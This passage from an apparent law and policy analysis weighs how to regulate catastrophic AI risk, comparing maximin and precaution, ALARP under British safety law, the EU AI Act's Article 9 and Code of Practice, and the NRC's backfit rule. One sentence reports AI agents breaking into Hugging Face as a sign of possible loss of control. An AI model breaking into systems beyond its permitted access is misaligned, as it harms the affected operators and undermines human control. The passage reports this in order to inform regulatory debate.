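A regulator who maximizes expected value would release the model to everyone if the chance of danger were 1%, restrict it to vetted customers at 10% and forbid release at 30%. A regulator who follows maximin would forbid release even if the chance were one in a million.

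Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under complete uncertainty, because nobody then knows that the chance of danger is one in a million. The objection does hold when the uncertainty is bounded. If the regulator knows that the chance of danger is between 0.02% and 0.05%, using maximin would mean ignoring that information.

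Farber prefers a rule that also takes account of the best outcome:

Score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how pessimistic the decision-maker is. At α = 1 the rule is maximin. Farber likes the α rule because an official has to answer only three questions: what is the worst outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the best, and how pessimistic to be. Politicians and the public can understand all three. But when there are only two possible outcomes, α enters the calculation in the same way as a probability. In the table above, setting α at 0.1 selects release to vetted customers, exactly as a 10% chance of danger does. The rule therefore still requires a guess, but an elected official has to make it openly, which may well be better than leaving it inside an expert's model.

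Farber also describes a method, developed at RAND, in which analysts test each policy against hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, redesign it and run the tests again. The goal is a policy that does tolerably well in most futures rather than the best policy for one forecast. Using this method for AI would first require a model of how the dangers arise, and such models are still immature.

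The 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells American agencies to present results for several plausible scenarios when they can't say how likely different futures are. Farber complained that the circular gives no guidance on how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. OMB later replaced that version, but the White House has since brought it back, so his complaint applies again.

### When the worst case should decide

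The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suited only cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care very little about what they could gain above the minimum it guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a precautionary principle for problems such as climate change. In his example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, nearly everyone would choose the second option, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, so a regulator need not respond to every imaginable disaster.

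The condition about gains is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Most people care more than a little about those gains, so Rawls's conditions do not hold for a permanent halt unless one thinks the benefits of more advanced AI are small or available by safer means.

They come much closer to holding for measures that take less money or time. If a developer spends $10 million on access controls, or waits two weeks for outside tests, society keeps almost all of the benefits. That makes maximin easier to defend as a reason for a particular safeguard than as a general attitude to AI. Critics complain that maximin is then trivial, because anyone would pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Sunstein accepts that real choices are seldom so easy. But legislators do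 reject such measures because nobody has proved the danger, and even a trivial argument is useful against that position.

Maximin also cannot rank options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. Suppose one country is considering a halt, but a careless developer elsewhere might carry on and cause the catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent. The worst outcome is then the same with or without the halt, so the regulator has to consider something else, such as how much the halt reduces the chance of that catastrophe.

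Money is a further limit. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser harms, some with a 90% chance of happening. If it spends all it can on removing even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the very likely harms. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but makes exceptions for several situations, including uncertainty about catastrophic outcomes.

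In the 2024 article, he recommends a crude kind of balancing. Even without probabilities, regulators can often say how much worse one worst case is than another and how much they would lose by avoiding it. If allowing a technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year and at worst a loss of $10 million, they should allow it. If the worst case is a catastrophe and the precaution costs little, they should take the precaution. He offers no formula for cases between these extremes and relies on judgment instead.

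### Margins of safety and options

Farber describes several versions of Sunstein's own precautionary principle for catastrophic harm, which differ in strength. The weakest requires regulators only to take very unlikely catastrophes into account. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, so regulators pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as a household does when it insures its home. In the strongest version, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Sunstein says the size of the margin should depend on what it costs, so cost still limits how much safety a regulator requires.

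Richard Posner, a judge and the father of the Posner who criticized the achievability test with Masur, thinks this is just cost-benefit analysis with some risk aversion added. Sunstein (2005) describes how he analyzed a particle accelerator that had a tiny chance of turning the Earth into a small dense sphere. Posner guessed that the chance was 1 in 10 million each year and valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion. Including this risk changed the accelerator's net benefit of about $400 million to a net loss of $100 million, so he concluded that nobody should build it. He called his estimate of the chance "arbitrary" and his estimate of the benefits a "wild guess".

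Posner thought that nobody could give even an arbitrary probability for sudden and extreme climate change, so he argued instead that modest cuts in emissions now are like buying an option to stop or slow warming later at a lower cost. A financial option is the right, but not the duty, to make a trade in the future, and people pay for it because they expect to know more by then. Sunstein generalizes the idea in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), arguing that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it.

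For example, a government could spend money now on inspectors, a register of the chips that train the largest models, and a tested procedure for suspending a model, without delaying anybody. If evidence of danger appeared three years later, the government could act within days instead of spending a year writing a law and hiring staff. Securing model weights also preserves the option of withdrawing a model, since a developer can withdraw its own service but can't recall a stolen copy. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can agree to pay for these measures, provided each would change their mind if the evidence changed.

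Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. A legislature can repeal a one-year delay, but it can't restore the lost time or bring back patients who died during the delay. The argument for keeping options open is strongest where waiting or preparing requires little sacrifice and the proposed step would close off many later choices.

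### The dispute over AI

John McGinnis, a law professor, rejects all this for AI. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he claims there is "an overwhelming case" against regulating existential risk now. He argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would obstruct useful work. He considers the risks neither imminent nor probable, and AI's benefits certain and large. He also argues that national rules would help hostile countries, and that no international agreement would work because nobody could verify it. He would subsidize AI that poses no existential threat and delay regulation until regulators know more.

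Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, answer that this kind of balancing is the wrong test. They rely on the precautionary principle in international law, whose best-known statement is in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under the declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues stress that cost-effectiveness differs from cost-benefit balancing. A regulator uses cost-benefit balancing to decide whether a goal is worth its cost, and cost-effectiveness to find the least costly way to reach a goal already chosen.

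The distinction is sound, but it leaves a large gap, because cost-effectiveness doesn't determine what the goal should be. Suppose a regulator wants to halve the chance of a model being stolen, and one method would cost $50 million and another $80 million. The $50 million method is more cost-effective, but the regulator still needs a reason to halve the chance rather than cut it by 90% or do nothing. Legislators disagree about that choice, and somebody has to make it by comparing costs and benefits, by finding out what the industry can achieve, or in some other way.

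Both sides appeal to Sunstein. McGinnis cites his book *Laws of Fear* for its criticism of the strong precautionary principle, while Druzin and colleagues cite it to show that Sunstein asks only for cost-effective responses to catastrophic risks, not cost-benefit analysis. The book gives McGinnis little support. In its chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein writes that an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" makes sense when people face catastrophic risks with no known probabilities, and that regulators might then do best to follow maximin. In his 2024 article, he names AI among the dangers that may justify "strong protective measures" when waiting to learn would be imprudent, and he accepts that this could lead to too many precautions.

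But Druzin and colleagues also claim too much. In the same article, Sunstein proposes a rough cost-benefit analysis of whether to follow maximin at all, and says that much depends on what a society loses by following it. Someone who takes his advice would readily require cheap safeguards against an AI catastrophe, but would have to think much harder about a long halt.

McGinnis's argument has other weaknesses. Calling a risk improbable is a claim about its probability and needs evidence, and a lack of consensus among experts is not evidence that the risk is small. He also wrote before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody died, but the break-in makes it harder to call loss of control remote. Current bills mostly cover the few companies that train the most capable models, so regulators don't have to sort safe research from dangerous research in advance. His worry about hostile countries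 is more serious, because a rule can fail if the dangerous work moves abroad.

The legal half of the reply is also uncertain. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty to regulate existential risk from AI, and that developers should have to prove their products safe. They acknowledge that lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires and whether it binds states outside environmental law. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on a river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. A government that wants developers to carry that burden will probably have to impose it by statute.

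### Precaution on both sides

The standard objection to precaution is that regulation creates dangers too. Sunstein's review gives the example of DDT, which governments banned to protect birds and people, although it was the most effective way to fight malaria in some poor countries. He concludes that a regulator who applied the precautionary principle consistently would have to forbid the measures it requires. Expensive rules may even cause deaths by making people poorer. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that one person dies for every $7 million or $15 million a society spends on such rules. Yun (2024) argues similarly in *The Folly of AI Regulation* that a rule can succeed against a particular harm and still leave society worse off if it slows innovation.

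Delaying advanced AI could lead to a very large number of deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths, and if it would prevent half of them, 30 million more.

Some people answer that failing to speed up a cure is not the same as killing someone. That distinction matters in law and in much of ordinary morality, but it doesn't help the patient, and a cost-benefit test ignores it. A better answer is that the two dangers differ in size. With 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay that causes 600,000 deaths would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. If the delay causes 30 million deaths, it would have to lower that chance by nearly 0.4 percentage points, which is much harder to believe. Nobody knows which death toll is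 closer to the truth, so the objection to long delays is strong.

Supporters of precaution can also narrow the principle, as Sunstein does, to cover only catastrophes. This removes most of the contradictions, since banning DDT and allowing it do not both threaten the survival of humanity. Some remain for AI, because someone who believes that AI will protect people from engineered pandemics, or that a hostile state will take the lead during a pause, sees a possible catastrophe whether AI development continues or pauses. The objection hardly applies to measures that delay nothing, such as better security or incident reporting. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) himself calls the weak version of precaution sensible. Under that version, a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate.

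### Guessing openly, or gathering evidence

Masur and Posner take a different view in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016). They ask how an agency can know that a rule's benefits exceed its costs if it hasn't put a figure on the benefits. They want agencies to make a best guess, as a business does when it invests in an untested product, then publish it and improve it as evidence comes in. An agency that leaves the figure blank is still guessing, because its decision about the rule assumes that the benefits are, or are not, large enough to justify it.

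Publishing a guess, such as that audits cut the yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points, would let others criticize it. But regulators would need feedback to improve the guess, and they would get very little about catastrophes. The guess could also look more reliable than it is after being copied from one table to another. Giving a range and stating which values would change the decision would be more honest than giving a single number.

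Others agree that the numbers are unreliable but disagree about what that implies for regulation. AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by computer scientists, has argued that uncertainty about AI risk counts against regulating it. A reply in Lawfare points out that regulators have long dealt with dangers they couldn't quantify exactly, and that only "the most radical libertarian" would wait for precise figures on a catastrophe. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show how strict regulation should be.

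California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice on this problem in September 2024, the month he vetoed a state bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note that experts disagree about the probability of severe and possibly irreversible harm, but they do not conclude that the state should wait for harm to occur. They say lawmakers should use modeling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. They see drawbacks to waiting as well as to acting, because early choices about a technology are hard to undo.

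Their main recommendations would produce better evidence. They favor requiring developers to publish more about their safety practices, protecting employees who report problems, legally protecting outside researchers who test models, and collecting reports of harm after release. These measures are options in Posner's sense, since they cost fairly little and make a later decision better informed. The measures also suit regulators who can't yet justify a strict rule with numbers.

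*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, argues instead for legal restraint. It responds to constant calls to "future proof" the law against new technologies, and counts more than 150 federal AI bills in a single Congress. Because a badly chosen rule can outlast the conditions that prompted it, there is good reason to start with rules that a legislature can easily revise. Most evidence-gathering measures are of that kind, but they mainly reveal dangers that give some warning. If a catastrophe came without smaller incidents beforehand, a reporting system would not detect the danger, and only safeguards already in place could have prevented it.

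## Reducing risk as far as is reasonable: the British rule and the EU AI Act

British safety law requires a company that creates a risk to adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. Engineers call the remaining level of risk ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Some lawyers read the EU's AI Act in much the same way, although parts of its text are stricter.

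### The rule from the coal mine

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Mr Edwards was walking along an underground mine roadway when part of it collapsed and killed him. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive to justify. His widow took the case to the Court of Appeal and won.

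The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of roads in their mines. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner could avoid liability for a breach only by proving that it had not been "reasonably practicable" to prevent it. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the sacrifice in "money, time or trouble" needed to avert it. An owner could meet the burden of proof by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

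The courts have said little more about how to apply the rule, so most of the detail comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

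A single inequality shows how the rule differs from a cost-benefit test. A measure is compulsory if:

C ≤ D × B

Here C is the cost of the measure, B is the value of the risk reduction, and D is what HSE calls the disproportion factor. A cost-benefit test sets D at 1. Under ALARP, D is higher, so a company may have to pay for a measure that costs more than the risk reduction is worth.

HSE has no formula for D. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

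HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* considers a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt 300 others. Using 2003 values, including about £1.34 million for each death, the benefit of removing this risk for the plant's 25-year life is £9,283. Under a cost-benefit test, the company would not have to spend more than that. If the benefit were multiplied by 10 to set the limit, the company might have to spend about £93,000.

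Even £93,000 is a small sum for preventing an explosion that could kill 20 people, because the explosion is so unlikely. A factor of 10 is also small compared with the uncertainty about AI, where the highest plausible benefit of a safeguard could easily be a thousand times the lowest. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than the size of the factor. HSE tells inspectors that the inputs can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that, the company has not made a compelling case against the measure, unless it used the most pessimistic inputs.

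An AI developer held to this standard could seldom prove that a plausible safeguard was grossly disproportionate. If an American agency can't quantify a benefit, that benefit may be treated as zero, but under the British rule the same lack of evidence counts against the company. This helps if the danger is real, but it gives the regulator no clear point at which to stop requiring more safeguards. However, HSE asks companies to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm and does not demand every conceivable precaution.

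### Which costs HSE counts

A company can't refuse a measure because it is short of money. HSE ignores a company's size and finances, so that all competitors face the same requirement. OSHA, by contrast, decided against a stricter chromium limit for American industries partly because electroplaters might not have been able to afford it. Under ALARP, a frontier developer that was losing money would have to build the same safeguards as a profitable one.

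HSE also counts only costs that the company bears, not costs to the public. If a measure halts production, the company can include its lost income, but if it will make the same sales later, it can include little more than the interest lost in the meantime. These rules make sense for a factory that closes for a month to install a guard. They would make a large difference for AI, because much of the loss from delay would fall on the public and so would not be counted.

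In the earlier example of testing before release, a cost-benefit test favored six weeks over 26. Most of the cost of the longer period was $520 million in delayed benefits to the public. HSE would leave out those delayed benefits and count only the $200 million cost of the tests, plus whatever the developer itself lost by waiting. The tests would avoid $390 million of expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer could refuse to test for 26 weeks only if it would lose more than $970 million by waiting.

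HSE's starting point also contributes to that result, because HSE compares each option with the present situation and then requires the one with the lowest residual risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. An economist would object that the extra 20 weeks add very little safety. HSE's guidance partly supports the developer here, because it also requires an additional barrier only if the cost of that barrier is not grossly disproportionate. A developer would therefore want to treat the extra weeks as a separate measure, while a regulator would want to treat the whole period as one.

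A government that used ALARP for AI would therefore have to decide whether to keep HSE's accounting rules. The rules work well for a requirement to secure model weights, where the developer pays nearly all of the cost, but badly for a compulsory delay, because they would leave out the public's losses.

HSE's treatment of transferred risk would be easier to apply to AI. If a company protects its workers by venting toxic fumes over the neighborhood, HSE subtracts the neighbors' extra risk from the benefit. An AI regulator could likewise subtract the extra risk abroad when a rule pushes dangerous work to another country.

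### Good practice, and the three zones

Most decisions about ALARP involve no arithmetic. Inspectors compare what a company does with "relevant good practice", meaning measures that HSE has already accepted as sufficient for that kind of risk. A company can't use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid good practice unless its alternative is at least as effective.

HSE warns that a whole industry can be doing too little, so common practice is not necessarily good practice. It also tells inspectors not to enforce a stricter standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. A best-performer rule, such as the American one for toxic air pollution, would require others to match those employers. When a technology is new and has little accepted good practice, as would usually be the case for frontier AI, companies have to follow the practice that exists and then compare the risk with the cost directly.

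ALARP is also only part of the British system. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three zones and gives rough boundaries for the risk of death:

| Zone | An individual's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must become safer or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
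| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | The company reduces the risk to ALARP and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, though the company must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE treats these figures as guidelines, and the upper limits rarely matter in practice. Even in mining and quarrying, the risk of death in 1999–2000 was 1 in 14,564, far below the limit for workers.

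The system combines a ceiling on risk with a weighted comparison of costs and benefits below it. HSE also describes a third approach, which requires "state of the art" controls in all circumstances. It would not use that approach alone because makers of wooden furniture would have to install the technology that keeps medicine factories clinically clean.

The figures for individual risk would be a poor guide to AI catastrophes. Britain has about 69 million people, so an AI-assisted attack that killed 50 of them every year would give each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 million, within the broadly acceptable zone. HSE recognises that averages can mislead in this way, and says that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each, and that judgments of gross disproportion should reflect this. A 1% yearly chance of human extinction would put each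 person's risk at 100 times the limit for the public.

### The attack on gross disproportion

British lawyers disagree about whether the word "gross" belongs in the test. The statutes require what is "reasonably practicable", and judges added the test of gross disproportion. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that this test was called "an unjustified gloss" on the statute in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about hearing loss among textile workers. SHP, a health and safety magazine, attributes the criticism to Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment.

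The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a government review published in November 2025, took up this criticism. It recommended legislation requiring companies to do what is proportionate to the risk, without having to show gross disproportion before refusing a measure. It also proposed that the government, not individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable. According to Minhinick in *Building our nuclear nation*, the reviewers blamed the existing system for making Britain one of the most expensive places to build nuclear power.

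In March 2026 the government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations but said it would achieve some of them by other means. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports an assessment that found significant progress on only ten of the recommendations, with some of the promised definitions of risk more than 90 days late. The nuclear regulator has published a policy in which it emphasizes that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law.

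The reviewers have a reasonable case on cost. If a company spends ten times the value of a risk reduction, the same money might save ten times as many people elsewhere. But a company that saves money by leaving out a safeguard has no duty to spend it on anyone's safety. The word "gross" also leaves a margin for errors in the estimates, which HSE says are most uncertain for rare and severe accidents. Dropping the word would make more sense for a well-understood industrial risk than for frontier AI.

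Changing one word could change what a developer has to build. The developer in the earlier example would have to build the disconnected network if the disproportion factor were 10, but probably not if the cost only had to be proportionate.

### Three versions of Article 9

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. Under Article 9, the provider of such a system must identify its risks, reduce them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The three institutions that negotiated the Act disagreed about how far the provider must reduce the risks.

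The European Commission proposed in 2021 that providers should reduce risks "as far as possible". The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to cover only risks that a provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The European Parliament added much more about reasonableness in 2023. The final text, which appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024, took something from each of the drafts:

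| Version | Residual risk must be | How far providers must reduce risk | Weighing against the system's benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | "judged acceptable" | "as far as possible" | Not mentioned |
| Parliament, 2023 | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "as far as technically feasible" | Required |
| Final Act, 2024 | "judged to be acceptable" | "as far as technically feasible" | Not mentioned |

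Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, compared the drafts during the negotiations. They argued that "as far as possible" was unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard. Their main evidence came from medical devices, for which European law already used the same phrase.

### What happened with medical devices

Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing risk. The 2009 version treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost if they gave much more weight to safety. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European edition of 2012 stated that manufacturers must reduce all risks as far as possible, without taking economic considerations into account.

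The private bodies that certify devices said they no longer knew "where to stop reducing risk" before a product could go on sale. Others in the industry doubted that businesses would ignore cost completely. One article advised companies that wanted to consider the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose".

Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe this as advice to conceal the cost-benefit analysis. Their suspicion is fair, although a company could also have honest reasons to keep its business planning separate from its safety file. Either way, an inspector who reads only the safety file won't see how cost influenced the design, so a rule meant to keep cost out of safety decisions may only have made the influence of cost harder to check.

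In practice, companies needed a point at which they could stop reducing risk, and they used the "state of the art". A manufacturer that used state-of-the-art controls could present this as evidence that it had reduced risks as far as possible. For medical devices, Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that the phrase meant something closer to current good practice in the industry than to the best that anyone can do, which turned a strict achievability test into a comparison with competitors.

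They expected the same to happen with AI, but also showed why the comparison could be poor. Google announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted and speed up its product reviews, because it feared losing to OpenAI. If a few large companies define good practice, competition between them can lower the legal standard for everyone.

This history shows that the rule confused people, but not that it failed. Fraser and Bello y Villarino have no figures on whether devices became safer, more expensive or slower to reach the market after 2012. They rely on the reactions of certifiers, consultants and others in the industry, who had to work under the rule and may have had reasons to complain.

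The EU later softened the requirement. Its current regulation on medical devices defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as the greatest reduction that does not worsen the balance between benefit and risk. For example, a manufacturer doesn't have to make an electric surgical tool less dangerous by cutting its power until it no longer works properly. The Commission copied the phrase into its AI proposal but left out the definition.

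Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the Parliament's approach, with its open comparison of costs, risks and benefits. They accepted that companies would be tempted to resolve every doubt in their own favor, so they proposed resolving doubts in favor of precaution and involving regulators and affected people in deciding what is acceptable. They also suggested ALARP as a compromise, partly because it allows the cost of a safety measure to be more disproportionate to its benefit as the risk grows, which suits a technology with a small chance of causing enormous harm.

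### Whether cost may count in the final text

Article 9 of the final Act does not mention cost. Its phrase "as far as technically feasible" leaves out economic feasibility, the other half of an achievability test. Read literally, it requires a provider to remove a risk whenever a method exists, even if the expense would end the product.

The drafting history supports that reading. The negotiators dropped Parliament's proposal to weigh safety measures against the benefits of the system, and they removed "reasonably" from the judgment of acceptability. EU lawmakers can include cost when they want to, as they did in the EU's data protection regulation, which lists the cost of implementation among the factors a company considers when choosing security measures.

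But other parts of Article 9 support the opposite reading. The final text kept the Council's limit, so the article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A provider could argue that the article doesn't cover a risk it can remove only at absurd expense. The measures must also be "appropriate and targeted" and strike "an appropriate balance", and the preamble calls for proportionate and effective measures.

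Cost can probably count a little, but a provider would be unwise to rely on it as a defense. Fraser and Bello y Villarino noted that Parliament's phrase was workable only alongside the other references to reasonableness in its draft. The negotiators kept the phrase but dropped several of those references, which brought back part of the problem Fraser and Bello y Villarino described.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann is more confident that cost counts. He reads Article 9 as a version of ALARP, under which a provider reduces risk until a further step would be grossly disproportionate. He also maps the Act's categories onto the British zones, with banned uses such as social scoring in the unacceptable zone, high-risk systems in the tolerable zone, and most other AI in the broadly acceptable zone.

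This would be a sensible way to run the system, but the Act mentions neither ALARP nor gross disproportion. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which the Act still uses for feedback loops in systems that keep learning, as equivalent to ALARP. The Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices. The comparison with the zones is loose too, because HSE's boundaries are yearly probabilities of death, whereas the EU sorts systems mainly by their use. Teichmann himself notes that the Act gives no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

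He is more persuasive on how the requirement changes over time. Providers must take account of the state of the art, so a residual risk that is acceptable today may become unacceptable when someone finds a way to remove it. He gives the example of an AI system that balances the load on an electricity grid. If others have fixed a rare fault in similar systems that could cause a blackout, a provider that leaves it unfixed will probably fail the test. If nobody knows how to fix it, the provider can argue that it has done enough. HSE is more cautious about new methods, which become compulsory in Britain only if their cost is not grossly disproportionate.

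Article 9 separately requires that residual risk be acceptable. This addresses a weakness of achievability tests, which require little when nobody knows how to make a system safe. A provider that has done everything feasible must still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and must keep the system off the market if it is not. The requirement works like a maximum level of risk, but the Act doesn't specify that level.

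### What frontier developers have to do

Article 9 covers high-risk systems, but the most capable general-purpose models come under different rules. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one of them. A developer must test such a model with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide "adequate" cybersecurity.

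Article 55 does not state how far a developer must reduce the risks. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

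The chapter's central test is whether each systemic risk is "acceptable". A developer must decide in advance how it will judge this, normally by defining measurable levels of dangerous capability. It must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer can't go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has made the risk acceptable, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

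This is a risk ceiling, and a developer can't justify exceeding it by citing the cost of compliance or the benefits of the model. But each developer proposes its own ceiling. A developer that wants to release a model quickly has a reason to set the ceiling high, and commercial considerations can influence that choice without appearing in the later comparison of the model's risk with the ceiling. The same thing may have happened with the separate documents for medical devices. The Code reduces this danger by requiring developers to justify their criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

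"State of the art" applies mainly to how developers test and analyze risks. The Code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. This is considerably stricter than the meaning the phrase acquired for medical devices. It is also stricter than the definition in a Commission request for AI standards, quoted by Fraser and Bello y Villarino, which does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. As a legal test, the Code's version resembles an achievability test without the requirement of economic feasibility. But a developer can run the excellent tests it requires and still leave a model dangerous.

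The Act's proportionality requirement limits developers' obligations less than many companies might hope. The Act requires the measures in a code to be proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. The Code applies this mainly to the depth of analysis and the amount of documentation, so a developer has to study a very dangerous model more closely than a fairly harmless one. Unlike a cost-benefit test, this does not involve judging whether one more safeguard is worth its price. A court might still take cost into account, since under a general principle of EU law public authorities should not impose burdens beyond what their aim requires.

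For security, "adequate" depends on which attackers a developer has to stop. The Code calls for developers to set a security goal that covers at least non-state outside attackers and disloyal insiders, plus other attackers depending on what the model can do. This minimum is close to RAND's level 3. It would leave out much of level 5, including the disconnected network, unless the developer or the AI Office decided to expect attacks from the most capable states.

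### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Article 9 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July the EU passed an amending law that moved the date to December 2027. Systems built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The technical standards meant to define "technically feasible" and "acceptable" in practice were not ready.

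The rules for frontier models are further along. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission's own evaluation of a model has raised a serious and substantiated concern, it can also order the developer to reduce the risk. It can restrict a model or have it withdrawn as well.

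Those powers are only a few months old, and the EU's courts have not had time to rule on how much risk is acceptable. The Commission could challenge a developer's safety margin, its choice of attackers or the level at which it considers a capability too dangerous. Until it does, developers will largely set the limits that apply to their own frontier models in Europe.

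## Whether cost alone may limit a requirement

If the only way to make a new model acceptably safe would bankrupt its developer, a regulator could let the developer continue with weaker safeguards or make it stop. Regulators of other industries have faced the same choice, and American law resolves it in three different ways.

An affordability limit stops requirements at the point where the industry can no longer pay for them. Workplace safety law uses this limit as the economic half of the achievability test. Under a two-step rule, the regulator sets a minimum level of safety without considering cost, then considers cost only for measures beyond that minimum. Under a cost-blind rule, the regulator never considers cost, and an activity that nobody can make safe enough has to stop.

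In the earlier example of stolen weights, access controls left a 1.5% yearly chance of theft, and adding isolated storage left 0.9%. Suppose the regulator decides that the public should not have to accept more than 1%. A two-step rule would require the controls and the storage whatever they cost, but not the disconnected network, which costs more than the harm it avoids. If the industry couldn't afford even the storage, an affordability limit would leave the chance of theft at 1.5%. The other two rules would forbid developers from keeping such a model.

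The affordability limit is easiest to defend when the people at risk would also suffer if the business closed. A textile worker may prefer breathing some dust to losing her job. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill don't work for a developer or own its shares, so they have little reason to accept the danger to keep the developer in business.

### The nuclear two-step rule

American nuclear law is the clearest working example of a two-step rule. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure that reactors provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety, and another section lets it require more. The hard cases concern backfits, which are changes the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission complained that the existing rule had not made the NRC systematically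 check whether older plants needed improvement. Others complained that the NRC was ordering expensive changes whether or not plants needed them. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule that generally allowed a backfit only if it substantially increased safety and the increase justified the cost.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued and argued that the NRC may never consider cost. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) but still struck down the rule. It held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and enforce it, without considering cost. For anything beyond that level, the NRC may consider cost and even apply a strict cost-benefit test.

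The NRC had already accepted that expense did not excuse a plant from meeting an existing minimum. It wanted to weigh costs only when it changed the minimum. The court rightly refused to allow this as well, because an agency that may consider cost when it defines "adequate" can lower the minimum whenever safety becomes expensive.

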